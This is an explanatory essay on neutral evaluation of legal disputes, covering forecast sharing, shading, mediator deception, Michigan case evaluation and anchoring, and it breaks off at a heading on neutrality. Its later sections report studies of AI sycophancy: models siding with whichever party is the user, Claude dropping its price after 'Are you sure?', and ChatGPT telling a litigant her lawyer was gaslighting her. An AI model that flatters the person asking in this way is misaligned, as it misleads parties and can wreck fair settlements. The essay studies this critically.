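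An accurate forecast also reflects the court's failings. The worker on the sample sheet was legally entitled to at least 44,110 pesos, but similar workers collected less than half of that on average, partly because employers avoid paying. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their forecast to telling families what schooling is worth, which helps them choose but does not improve the schools. A court that counted every extra settlement as a success would have less reason to improve how judgments are collected.

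Quicker settlements can help people outside the dispute by giving judges more time for other cases. Even this benefit may shrink. The researchers point out that if the court becomes faster, more dismissed workers may use it.

The usual measures of a settlement program are sensible for a court to track, but a program could do well on most of them while one side routinely settled for too little. Anderson and Pi (2004), in *Evaluation of the Early Mediation Pilot Programs*, judged five California programs by the trial rate, the time cases took, the parties' satisfaction, their costs and the court's workload. The RAND study, *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation*, also looked at payments.

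A settled case never gets a judgment to compare with the settlement, so it has to be compared with similar cases. A court could give forecasts in half of its cases, chosen at random as in Mexico City, and follow every case to the end, including those that don't settle. It would record what each side paid or received after costs, and when. If the court also sorted the cases by strength before anyone saw a forecast, it could check whether claimants with strong cases receive less when there is a forecast than similar claimants do without one, and whether respondents with strong defenses pay more. In the Mexico City data, this check would focus on the large awards, which became rarer when workers received a forecast.

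## Whether both sides should hear the same thing

The worker and the employer received the same sheet in the first phase of the Mexico City experiment and different sheets in the second. Every evaluator must choose whether to give both sides the same report, add a private note for each side, or replace the common report with a separate message to each.

A shared report is the easiest to trust, because each side knows exactly what the evaluator told the other and will quickly point out mistakes. But it also exposes each side's weak points. If the evaluator writes that the builder's only evidence of approval is his own memory of a conversation, the owner's lawyer knows what to attack in court. The evaluator could instead tell the builder this in a private note, which could also cover matters that concern him alone, such as whether he can wait 14 months for his money. Separate messages let the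 evaluator choose the figures each side most needs to hear, but neither side can check what the other was told.

### The two Mexico City sheets

Sadka and colleagues changed the sheets partly to make them quicker to explain. The court's conciliators also suggested a new layout that would show both sides the expected settlement, then show each side what it risked by refusing to settle. Workers saw how often workers collected nothing, while employers saw the average amount workers collected when they won a judgment and the amount the worker was legally entitled to.

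The case on the first-phase sample sheet shows how differently these figures read. In the second-phase layout, it would have looked roughly like this:

| | Worker's sheet | Employer's sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected settlement | 26,052 pesos | 26,052 pesos |
| Without a settlement | About 90% of workers collect nothing | Workers who win and collect get 50,925 pesos on average |
| Legal minimum | Not shown | 44,110 pesos |

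All of these figures come from the data, but neither side would have seen that workers like this one recovered only about 5,000 pesos on average when they did not settle. The worker could come close to guessing that average from the 90% chance of recovering nothing. An employer who took 50,925 pesos as the likely cost of continuing would overestimate it by a factor of ten.

The separate sheets have a reasonable defense. The assistant had about five minutes, so it made sense to concentrate on the risk each side was most likely to neglect. It also warned everyone that the figures were averages and that any one case could differ. Both sheets encouraged settlement, so the layout did not openly favor either side.

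But the employers' lawyers in the second phase were already overestimating their risk. On average, they gave their own side a 40% chance of winning, which implies 60% for the worker, while the model gave the worker 33%. Their sheet left out the figure that would have corrected them. An evaluator who picks each side's figures for their effect on settlement is not neutral, even if every figure is true. Printing both figures on both sheets would have added one line. The separate sheets don't seem to have produced more settlements than the shared one, although the cases in the two phases differed in other ways.

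### Giving each side a different forecast

An evaluator could go further and shade the forecast itself, telling each side that its chances are worse than they are. Suppose the claimant in the $100,000 dispute has a 55% chance of winning, and each side faces $15,000 in further costs. If both sides fully believe that forecast, any settlement from $40,000 to $70,000 suits them both. If the evaluator instead tells the claimant that the claimant's chance is 45%, and tells the respondent that it is 65%, the claimant will accept as little as $30,000 and the respondent will pay as much as $80,000, which widens the range from $30,000 to $50,000.

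Shading adds little here because the honest forecast already leaves plenty of room to settle. It is more tempting when the parties barely change their estimates in response to a forecast. Suppose they start at 80% and 40%, as before, but move only a fifth of the way toward the forecast they hear.

| What the evaluator tells them | Claimant's belief | Claimant's minimum | Respondent's belief | Respondent's maximum |
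|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to both | 75% | $60,000 | 43% | $58,000 |
| 45% to the claimant, 65% to the respondent | 73% | $58,000 | 45% | $60,000 |

The parties remain $2,000 apart after hearing the honest forecast but can settle after hearing the shaded ones. Shading also brings both parties slightly closer to the truth. A mediator who has spent years watching people ignore good advice may be tempted to shade forecasts for these reasons.

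But the evaluator can't know in advance how far a party will move, and shading does the most harm to the people who trust the evaluator most. A claimant who trusts the evaluator completely might settle for $32,000 after hearing 45%, although continuing the case was worth $40,000 to her.

The parties may also find out that they were told different numbers. The claimant heard a low number and the respondent a high one, so each has a reason to keep its own quiet, but their offers can reveal them. A respondent who believed 45% would pay no more than $60,000. If it offers $65,000, the claimant can work out that it probably heard a higher number, and she will hold out for more. Lawyers can also compare evaluations once a case is over, and insurers see many of them. With an AI evaluator, anyone able to submit the same file as each side in turn could see the difference directly.

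Shading stops working once the parties expect it. A claimant who knows that the evaluator takes off 10 points will hear 45% and think 55%. A respondent who knows that it adds 10 points will hear 65% and also think 55%, so the settlement range is the same as with an honest forecast.

The suspicion also hurts an honest evaluator. If it tells both sides 55%, the claimant will raise that to 65% and the respondent will lower it to 45%. The settlement range then runs only from $50,000 to $60,000, a third as wide as when the parties trusted the same forecast. If the respondent is an insurer that knows about the shading and the claimant does not, the range runs from $30,000 to $70,000, with all the extra room at the claimant's expense.

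### Why a mediator keeps secrets

A neutral still has good reasons to keep some things from each side. In 1994 the law professors Ian Ayres and Jennifer Gerarda Brown argued that mediators can create value by controlling the flow of private information, for instance by passing on only a vague version of what one side said in confidence. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyzes how much a mediator can achieve this way. It models wars between states but notes that private information can also explain costly trials.

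Here is their model with figures closer to those in a lawsuit. Two parties dispute $100,000, and a fight would use up $20,000 of it. Each party privately knows whether its position is strong or weak, and 40% of parties are strong. If two evenly matched parties fight, each gets $40,000 on average. If a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party gets $60,000 and the weak one $20,000. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects $52,000 from a fight, so it will refuse an even split of $50,000 each.

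The mediator asks each party in private whether it is strong or weak, then either proposes a split or walks away and lets them fight. Solving the model for these figures gives the following best procedure for 1,000 disputes:

| Parties | Disputes | $60,000 to the strong party, $40,000 to the weak | Even split | No proposal, so they fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 360 | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| One strong, one weak | 480 | 360 | 120 | 0 |
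| Both strong | 160 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

A strong party that receives an even offer can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Across the 1,000 disputes, 120 strong parties get this offer against a weak opponent, and another 120 get it against a strong one (two in each of the 60 disputes between strong parties). Fighting would therefore bring $50,000 on average, no better than accepting. If the mediator revealed that the opponent was weak, the strong party would insist on $60,000.

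The 100 fights discourage lying. If the mediator found a settlement for every pair that claimed to be strong, weak parties would claim to be strong too. Under this procedure, a weak party can expect $47,000 whether it lies or not. If the parties instead had to declare their strength to each other, a weak party would lose more by admitting its weakness, because the opponent would always use the admission. It would therefore take more fights to keep parties honest. With these figures, the best version of direct talks in which both sides tell the truth leads to about 133 fights.

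The advantage depends on demanding conditions. The mediator has to be willing to walk away from disputes it could settle, and Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. The secrets also have to be about who would win. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay had earlier found that private mediation had no advantage when the secrets were about how much a fight would cost each party.

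The mediator in this model also never states anything false. It proposes splits by a procedure that both sides understand, and says nothing else. A forecast is different, because it tells a party what the evaluator believes. An evaluator who announced 50% for a case it put at 60%, to hide one side's weakness, would be misstating its opinion. The model is a good argument for keeping a party's secrets, but it doesn't justify distorting a forecast.

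Private sessions also have a simpler use, which is to help each party evaluate the merits of its own position. Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* models a mediator who does this by going back and forth between the parties. A private note could do some of this, for instance by showing the builder the weak points in his evidence. The owner should get the same help with his own case, since a party that learns about a weakness early may be able to fix it before trial.

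### Deception in private sessions

Some mediators also mislead the parties. EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings for an ethics event at Columbia Law School, includes a 2000 essay in which James Coben, a law professor and mediator, writes that mediators "routinely and unabashedly engage in manipulation and deception" to produce settlements. In an early private session, a mediator may exaggerate the parties' progress to keep them negotiating. When a deal is close, the mediator may exaggerate the risk of failure to get the last concession.

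Coben takes two worse examples from the writer John Cooley. In one, the mediator passes on a false demand that can be dropped later to close the deal. In the other, the mediator lets a party think its offer reached the other side when it did not.

Mediators defend such tactics as a way to help the parties reach their own agreement. Coben doubts that an agreement is really the parties' own if someone manipulated them into it. He adds that only experienced parties expect these tactics.

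Even so, Coben is not convinced that legislation is the answer. When he wrote, Florida barred mediators from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, and Minnesota barred them from knowingly making any false statement of fact or law. He thinks such rules would deter the most extreme deception, but most manipulation is too subtle for them to catch. He suggests that parties may do best to arrive expecting manipulation.

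That may be sensible advice for dealing with a mediator, who can still carry offers between parties that don't fully believe the mediator's comments. It doesn't work for an evaluator, because a party that expects a false forecast has no reason to listen to the forecast.

The usual excuse for exaggeration in negotiation doesn't apply to evaluators either. In a second essay in the same readings, Coben explains that American lawyers' ethics rules leave wide room for statements about what a claim is worth, because negotiators do not ordinarily take them as statements of fact. In effect, he writes, a lie doesn't count if the listener should not reasonably rely on it. But the parties go to a neutral evaluator to get an estimate they can rely on. An evaluator could also defend a shaded forecast as an opinion, so a ban on false statements of "fact" might not cover it. A rule for evaluators should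 therefore mention forecasts explicitly.

### Michigan's single figure and secret answers

Michigan's courts use a procedure called case evaluation, which is roughly the reverse of shading because both sides hear the same figure but each keeps its answer secret for a time. State Rules' *Rule 2.403. Case Evaluation* gives the current text, as amended on October 1, 2025. A panel of three hears lawsuits that are mainly about money or dividing property. Neither side may discuss the case privately with the panel before the hearing. Each side normally gets up to 15 minutes to speak, and the panel then values each claim in writing.

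According to Michigan Courts' *Case Evaluation*, part of a guide for judges, each side then has 28 days to accept or reject the figure, and silence counts as rejection. Nobody may disclose either side's answer until the 28 days are over. If both sides accept, the court enters judgment for that amount, unless the respondent pays it first. If either side rejects it, the case continues toward trial. If a judge is deciding the case without a jury, the parties may not reveal the figure until the judge has ruled.

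Keeping each side's answer secret makes it safer to accept the panel's figure. Suppose the panel names $55,000. If the respondent could see that the claimant had accepted, it would know she was willing to take that amount, and it could reject the figure and offer $50,000. But the secrecy ends after 28 days, when the court clerk tells each side how the other answered, so a claimant who accepts alone still reveals that she would have taken $55,000. The clerk could fix this by announcing only whether both sides had accepted, because a respondent who had rejected the figure would then learn nothing about her answer.

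According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, a party that alone rejected a unanimous figure used to face sanctions. It generally had to pay the other side's costs, including reasonable lawyers' fees, unless it did more than 10% better at trial. Gerish (2021), in *Mandatory Case Evaluation Soon to be Thing of the Past in Michigan*, reported that the sanctions would end on January 1, 2022, and that parties would be able to agree on another process instead of case evaluation, although a state statute requiring case evaluation remained in force. Under the current rule, a court can still order case evaluation if the parties have not chosen an alternative.

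Even with the sanctions in place, all the parties accepted the figure in fewer than 20% of cases, according to members of the Michigan Supreme Court's Case Evaluation Court Rules Review Committee. This is a poor result for a single common figure, but the committee's *Report to the Michigan Supreme Court* (2019) lists other possible reasons for it: some hearings took only 10 to 15 minutes, some panelists lacked expertise in the subject, and the evaluation came late in the lawsuit. Some members also reported that the figure helped in later negotiations, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

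The committee also found a more basic problem. The rule had never made clear whether the figure should be the claim's value or a sum the parties might accept as a settlement. For a weak claim, the two can differ widely. A panel that thinks a claim is worthless should value it at zero, but few claimants would accept that, and the respondent might still pay $5,000 to avoid the cost of a trial.

An evaluator can avoid this confusion by giving the forecast and any proposed settlement separately. In the $100,000 dispute, it could tell both sides that the claimant has a 55% chance of winning and, if they want a proposal, suggest $55,000. It could then collect each side's answer privately. The evaluator can keep its forecast honest this way, and neither side has to reveal what it would accept unless both agree.

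### When a private fact changes the forecast

*Managing a conflict* (Balzer, 2021) points out that disputants may be reluctant to reveal private information, so the process has to give them a reason to share it. Confidentiality is one such reason, but it causes trouble when the secret affects the forecast. Suppose the evaluator has told both sides that the claimant has a 55% chance of winning. The respondent then admits in a private session that its main witness has changed his story and now supports the claimant, which raises the evaluator's estimate to 75%.

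If the evaluator tells both sides 75%, it gives away the respondent's secret without repeating anything the respondent said. The claimant sees the forecast jump by 20 points right after the respondent's private session and can guess that the respondent admitted something damaging. Giving a range instead of a single figure won't hide a change this large. Refusing to update the forecast is also a clue if the evaluator normally updates it. Proposed settlements can reveal secrets in the same way. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a strong party that is offered $60,000 knows that its opponent is weak.

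Keeping quiet can be just as bad. If the evaluator tells the claimant that 55% is still its best forecast, it is lying to her. She might then settle for $45,000 when continuing the case is worth $60,000.

The San Francisco court's rules avoid most of this by barring private contact until the evaluator has put the evaluation in writing. The common forecast then can't reveal a secret, because the evaluator hasn't heard any. The evaluator should date the forecast, state that it rests only on what both sides have seen, and add that nothing said in private will change it. Every common report has to include that last statement, because adding it only after hearing a secret would suggest that there was one.

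The evaluator can then tell the respondent in a private note that the claimant's chance is now about 75%. The two sides have different numbers, but the evaluator isn't shading either one, because it believes both and each side knows what its own number is based on. If the respondent accepts the new figure, the most it will pay rises from $70,000 to $90,000.

The claimant still doesn't know about the witness, so she may settle for less than her case is worth. But she would not have known without the private session either, and the respondent now at least has a reason to offer more. The evaluator can also urge the respondent to disclose the change. It should not help the respondent hide anything the law requires them to hand over.

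A human evaluator who has heard a secret can't forget it, and might reveal it by accident in a later conversation. Developers can avoid this problem in an AI system by having one copy of the model write the common report and answer questions about it, while other copies run the private sessions. The copy that discusses the forecast with the claimant can't leak the respondent's secret or lie about it, because that copy never receives the secret.

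The drawback is that a copy hearing only one side can't spot trades between the sides, such as a smaller payment in return for a faster one. If both sides agree, another copy could receive confidential information from each and suggest terms. It should not give forecasts, because they would draw on the same information.

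## Anchoring and the order in which numbers are given

Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates and offers to move toward a stated number, whether or not that number is informative. It is easy to confuse with learning, because a party who hears a good forecast should move toward it as evidence about the case. A claimant who lowers her estimated chance of winning from 80% to 60% after hearing a forecast of 55% may have learned something, or she may have been anchored. Anchoring does harm when it moves her further than the forecast's accuracy warrants.

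### How far a forecast should move a party

The right distance depends on how accurate the forecast is compared with the party's own estimate. If their errors are unrelated and neither leans to one side, the party should move this share of the way toward the forecast:

share = (party's typical error)² / [(party's typical error)² + (forecast's typical error)²]

If a party's own estimate and the evaluator's forecast are both typically off by 15 points, the party should move halfway to the forecast. If the party is typically off by 20 points and the forecast by 10, the party should move 80% of the way (20²/(20² + 10²) = 400/500). Most parties' estimates favor their own side, which is a reason to move further, but some parties know things the evaluator doesn't, which is a reason to move less. A number rolled on dice has no bearing on the case, so any movement toward it is anchoring.

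Suppose the claimant in the $100,000 dispute has a 55% chance of winning, but the evaluator announces 70%, 15 points too high. The two sides initially estimate the claimant's chance at 80% and 40%, and the evaluator's record justifies each side moving halfway toward the announced number.

| How far each side moves | Settlement range after hearing 55% | Settlement range after hearing 70% | Rise in the middle of the range |
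|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | $52,500 to $62,500 | $60,000 to $70,000 | $7,500 |
| 80% of the way | $45,000 to $67,000 | $57,000 to $79,000 | $12,000 |

The $7,500 is the ordinary cost of relying on an imperfect forecast. The other $4,500 comes from anchoring, and here the respondent pays it. If the forecast were 15 points too low, the claimant would lose the same amount. Anchoring also widens the settlement range from $10,000 to $22,000, so it could raise the settlement rate.

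People can also adjust their estimates too little when they are given a number. The dismissed workers in Mexico City moved their estimates only about a tenth of the way toward the forecasts they received, so a remedy that simply makes people resist numbers could do more harm than good.

### Judges and numbers they should ignore

Law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have tested anchoring on working judges with hypothetical cases. Their 2015 paper, *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, describes the main experiments. In one, federal magistrate judges read about a claimant whom a delivery truck had badly injured. The respondent admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of suit in federal court.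 The motion was meritless and nearly all of them denied it. They then awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who never saw the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000. The legal news site Above the Law gives the group sizes as 50 and 66.

In another version, judges were told that they had presided over a failed settlement conference and reminded that they could not use what the parties had said there. Judges who learned that the claimant had demanded $10 million awarded $2,210,000 on average, compared with $808,000 for judges who heard only that the claimant wanted a lot of money. The medians were much closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a few huge awards account for much of the difference between the averages. A demand of $175,000 lowered awards.

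Even a figure mentioned in passing affected judges' awards. In a discrimination case, the claimant mentioned a similar person who had won damages on a "court TV show". Administrative law judges who heard that the TV award was $415,300 gave a median award of $50,000, while those who heard no figure gave a median of $6,250. Asking the judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect.

Rachlinski and colleagues concede that most of these numbers carried some information. A motion to dismiss can suggest that the respondent thinks the case is worth little, and a settlement demand is relevant to a claim's value even though judges must ignore it. The exception is a German experiment in which judges rolled dice before choosing a sentence. The total still influenced them, but the exercise was so odd that they may not have taken it seriously.

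The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2011) studied the deliberations of real civil juries in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* and found jurors wanted guidance on amounts but were critical of the figures lawyers suggested. Parties may be less critical of an evaluator's figure, since they came to the evaluator for one.

### Opening figures in negotiation

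*Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) combined 19 results from 16 articles on simulated negotiations. The overall correlation between the starting figure, usually an opening offer, and the final deal was 0.497, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.54 when negotiators had little other information, 0.38 when they knew something about the other side's position, and 0.37 when they were experienced. These differences are uncertain because few studies involved well-informed or experienced negotiators.

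Orr and Guthrie interpret their overall correlation to mean that the final price rises by about 50 cents for every extra dollar in the opening offer. That doesn't follow, because a correlation measures how closely two numbers move together, not how much one changes with the other. If opening demands typically varied by $40,000 and settlements by only $4,000, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that settlements rose by about five cents for every extra dollar demanded.

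Two of the experiments they describe measure the effect more directly. In one, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 elsewhere. They paid $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 on average, or about 32 cents more for each extra dollar in the tip. In the other, insurance professionals advised on settling a claim for a car accident. None would have paid the full policy limit, but those who read that the limit was $500,000 would have paid up to $79,352 on average, compared with $51,111 for those who read that it was $150,000. That is only eight cents more for each extra dollar of the limit, and a second experiment with insurers found no clear effect.

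The truck buyers were more like parties who hear a forecast, because their figure came from outside the negotiation and they had good reason to use it. Part of the 32 cents was therefore sensible learning. The same is true of many results in the meta-analysis, because the other side can learn something from an opening offer about what the person making it will accept.

This research is also a reason to give a forecast. If the evaluator stays silent, the first number will be one side's demand. Orr and Guthrie advise negotiators to rely on the results of comparable cases instead of the opponent's opening figure, and a forecast based on such cases protects both sides in the same way. It therefore makes sense to give the forecast before the parties exchange offers, although nobody seems to have tested whether this works better than giving it afterwards.

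### How close settlements came to the forecast in Mexico City

Sadka and colleagues worried that parties might take the forecast for an expert's opinion and settle for the predicted amount. They compared every settlement with the model's prediction and found that 29% fell within a quarter of the predicted amount when the parties had seen the forecast, compared with 24% when they hadn't.

The predicted settlement for the worker on the sample sheet was 26,052 pesos, so "within a quarter" means between about 19,500 and 32,600 pesos. Most parties did not copy the figure they were given, since 71% of the settlements reached with a forecast differed from it by more than a quarter. The researchers conclude that the forecast served only as a guide for initial bargaining.

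The comparison can't rule out anchoring, though. If the forecast had raised this worker's settlement from 10,000 pesos to 18,000, the effect would have been large, but the settlement would still count as far from the prediction. Most workers were also absent from their hearings, which would reduce any effect on them.

The five-point gap doesn't prove that anchoring occurred either, because parties who learned from an accurate forecast would also settle closer to it. The forecast also changed which cases settled, adding mostly cases with modest predicted amounts, which the model may predict better. The gap could also be due to chance. If the comparison covers every settlement in the first two phases, roughly 500 with a forecast and 280 without, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

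A court could measure how strongly forecasts anchor settlements without giving anyone a false number. It could build two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, and choose at random which model's forecast the parties see. Suppose the two forecasts for each case differ by 10,000 pesos, and parties who see the higher one settle for 3,000 pesos more on average. Each extra peso in the forecast then raises the settlement by 30 centavos. The court could compare that effect with how much the forecast should influence settlements, given the models' accuracy.

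### People who see an AI's figure

No published experiment seems to have given judges, lawyers or negotiators an AI forecast of a civil dispute and measured how much it changed their own figures. The closest research is about criminal justice.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites studies that found much less deference. In one, judges followed an algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, and in others they often overrode it. These rates don't isolate anchoring, because an official or judge who agrees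 with the system might have reached the same view without it.

Public opinion is unlikely to reveal when a reviewer relies too much on the AI. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants generally saw algorithms as less fair than human judges, but the difference disappeared when a human had the final say, even if the human barely checked the algorithm's recommendation. Among Black liberal participants, the difference shrank but did not disappear. The parties to an AI-drafted award may therefore be satisfied with a human review that adds very little.

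### Figures that anchor the AI

The many numbers in the parties' submissions may anchor the AI itself before anyone sees its forecast. The evidence for this is also indirect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) notes that researchers have documented many biases in language models but have hardly studied them in judicial work. It tests two biases other than anchoring, sympathy for victims and deference to prestige.

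In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested anchoring in recent models with 50 factual questions. Before answering, each model saw the right answer multiplied or divided by 1.5, and read that the number came from a random number generator. If the right answer is 300, the two numbers are 450 and 200. On Jhang's index, 0 means that the numbers had no effect, and 1 means that the answers moved as far as the numbers did. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.95, which corresponds to answers of about 440 and 204 in this example. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.04, which corresponds to about 305 and 295.

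GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also barely affected. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is only weakly reassuring, because the model already knew too many of the answers. A model that knows the height of a building can ignore a random number, but nobody can look up what a builder's claim is worth. Sonnet's result is more encouraging because it passed the same check for prior knowledge.

Other studies have found mixed results. Jhang reports that Takenami and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found less anchoring in reasoning models that negotiated prices, while Lou and Sun (2026) found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models they tested. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found anchoring in most tests of six open models, with large differences between models.

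*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts and found that showing them an earlier score shifted the grades of seven. An evaluator that reconsiders a case after new evidence should therefore work from the full file without seeing its old forecast. The drawback is that the new forecast may differ from the old one only because of random variation between runs.

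*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) examined how models respond when a user suggests a price. After a single "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the user's price, even an implausible one. ChatGPT was more cautious. A builder might raise his forecast by asking an evaluator the same question, so the evaluator should change its figure only when a party supplies new evidence or identifies a specific error.

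### Remedies and what they cost

The best tested remedy is to ask people to record their own estimate before they see the forecast. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. People who gave their own judgment before seeing the wrong rating were more accurate than those who saw the rating first. In the larger of the study's two experiments, judging first made no clear difference when the AI was right.

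Writing down an estimate before seeing the forecast takes a party a few minutes, but a claimant who has written down 80% may feel bound to defend it. The workers in Mexico City stated their chances before they saw the forecast and then changed their estimates very little, though no comparison group skipped that step, so it may not have been the cause. Each side should keep its estimate private, because it reveals what that side might accept. The step takes much longer for a human arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft, since forming an independent view means reading the whole case, which uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

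Putting the reasons before the figure takes almost no effort, but none of these studies tests whether it helps the people who read a forecast. Research on whether giving reasons improves the estimate itself is discouraging. Judges in the TV-show experiment were still influenced by the anchor when they explained their awards. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), which tested how well models predict damages at the European Court of Human Rights, found that the models' reasoning often looked plausible while the amounts were badly off.

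An experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe suggests why. People who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower figures for a giraffe's weight in pounds, but their estimates of its height didn't change. They pictured the giraffe correctly but misjudged how many pounds it weighed. Good reasons could similarly help a builder understand his case accurately without helping him put a dollar figure on it. Useful reference figures may help more than reasons do. In *From Meaning to Money*, an experiment with mock jurors, meaningful numbers helped people choose awards that matched their own sense of the injury. An evaluator could offer the same help by listing awards from similar cases next to its reasons.

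Giving a range instead of a single figure is also largely untested as a way to reduce anchoring. People may overlook the range's width, and each side can focus on the end it prefers. Suppose the evaluator says 45% to 65% in the $100,000 dispute. If the claimant remembers 65% and the respondent remembers 45%, the settlement range runs from $50,000 to $60,000. If both had believed 55%, it would have run from $40,000 to $70,000. This is another reason to give a best estimate with any range. Asking the AI itself for several estimates is also unreliable. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

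Telling an evaluator to ignore the parties' demands when it estimates damages is the weakest of the four remedies. Judges couldn't ignore settlement demands, and Lou and Sun found that instructions to ignore an anchor didn't work on the models they tested. An AI system's developers can do better by keeping the demand out of the file. In the builder's case, one copy of the model would delete the $100,000 claim and any settlement offers, and another would estimate the award from the contract rates, the invoices and the inspection report. The second copy would see the demand only after making its estimate, to check for items it had missed and apply any legal limit on the award. This seems well worth trying, although it takes extra processing and the first copy may delete something useful, such as the builder's breakdown of his costs.

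Deleting numbers from a file doesn't correct for the ones a party left out. Shaw and Larson (2026), in *Requesting Less, Winning More*, describe American claimants' lawyers who drop small claims for medical bills because they believe a low figure would pull down the jury's award for pain and suffering. The evaluator won't see that figure in the file, so it should ask for the bills even if the claimant isn't trying to recover them.

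## Whether the AI favors the side it is talking to

An AI evaluator's forecast can also shift depending on who asks for it. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or favor the user it is talking to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example: a chatbot will probably agree with a user who thinks movies are getting longer, and probably also with one who thinks they are getting shorter. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers adjust chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement.

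Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the user may be right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, which suggests it wasn't simply flattering the user. Similarly, a claimant who hears that she has a 70% chance of winning can't tell whether the system is favoring her or she has a strong case. She would need to know what it would tell the respondent about the same file.

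### How a tilt toward the user affects settlement

Both sides of a dispute can consult the same chatbot, and it may tell each of them that they will probably win. When someone asks for ordinary advice, there is usually no opposing side asking about the same problem.

Suppose the claimant in the $100,000 dispute has a 55% chance of winning. The claimant initially puts that chance at 80%, and the respondent puts it at 40%. Each side consults the system alone and moves its estimate halfway toward the forecast it hears.

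| Tilt toward the user | Claimant hears | Respondent hears | Claimant's minimum | Respondent's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% | $52,500 | $62,500 |
| 5 points | 60% | 50% | $55,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 points | 65% | 45% | $57,500 | $57,500 |
| 15 points | 70% | 40% | $60,000 | $55,000 |

A tilt of 10 points leaves only one sum that both sides would accept, and a tilt of 15 leaves none. With a 15-point tilt, the system tells the claimant it has a 70% chance of winning and the respondent it has a 60% chance, which add up to 130%. This is the reverse of shading. A developer who checked only whether forecasts were right on average would miss it if claimants and respondents used the system equally often, because the two forecasts of the claimant's chances, 70% and 40%, still average 55%.

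Giving both sides the same report ensures that they see the same estimate, although that estimate could still favor whichever side submitted the file. The greater danger is in what a party reads alone, such as a private note, a follow-up conversation with the evaluator, or an answer from a separate chatbot.

Sycophancy may even undo a settlement. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* discusses *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a woman who had settled a disability dispute with the insurer in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he refused because she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, followed by dozens of other filings. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT drafted the motion, which the court denied. This is mostly the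 insurer's account, and she might have gone back to court anyway. But a neutral answer would at least have explained that courts seldom set aside a signed release just because one side regrets it.

### The same dispute with the sides swapped

Christian and Mazor (2026) test this problem most directly, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They prepared 60 disputes in 15 categories, including an overhanging tree, a loan and the custody of a child. Each dispute had two paragraphs that told the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The model always saw both paragraphs in full, then had to say which party it would side with, answering only "You" or "Them".

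The researchers varied only which paragraph they labeled as the user's side and which paragraph came first. Two labelings and two orders for each of the 60 disputes gave 240 prompts. A model that judged only the content would support the same party regardless of the labels.

GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits (natural logarithms of odds) higher, on average, when the position belonged to the user than when it belonged to the other party. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the difference was 16.10. Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced, and the 9.34 logits are split equally between the version where one party is the user and the version where the other is. The odds in the user's favor would then be e^4.67, or about 107 to 1, in each version, so GPT-4.1 would side with the user about 99% of the time, whichever party that was. For Qwen, the odds would be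 about 3,000 to 1.

Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favored the other party in a minority of them. Christian and Mazor point out that these errors don't cancel out, because favoring one user in a custody dispute doesn't help another user who unfairly loses a loan dispute.

The test probably exaggerates how far a percentage forecast would move. The models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, and were asked whose side they would take rather than who would win in court. But a shift much smaller than 9 logits can still eliminate the settlement range. In the $100,000 dispute, moving the forecast from 55% to 65% is a shift of about 0.4 logits, and shifting each side's forecast that far in its favor is enough to leave no settlement both would accept.

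### Telling the model to be neutral

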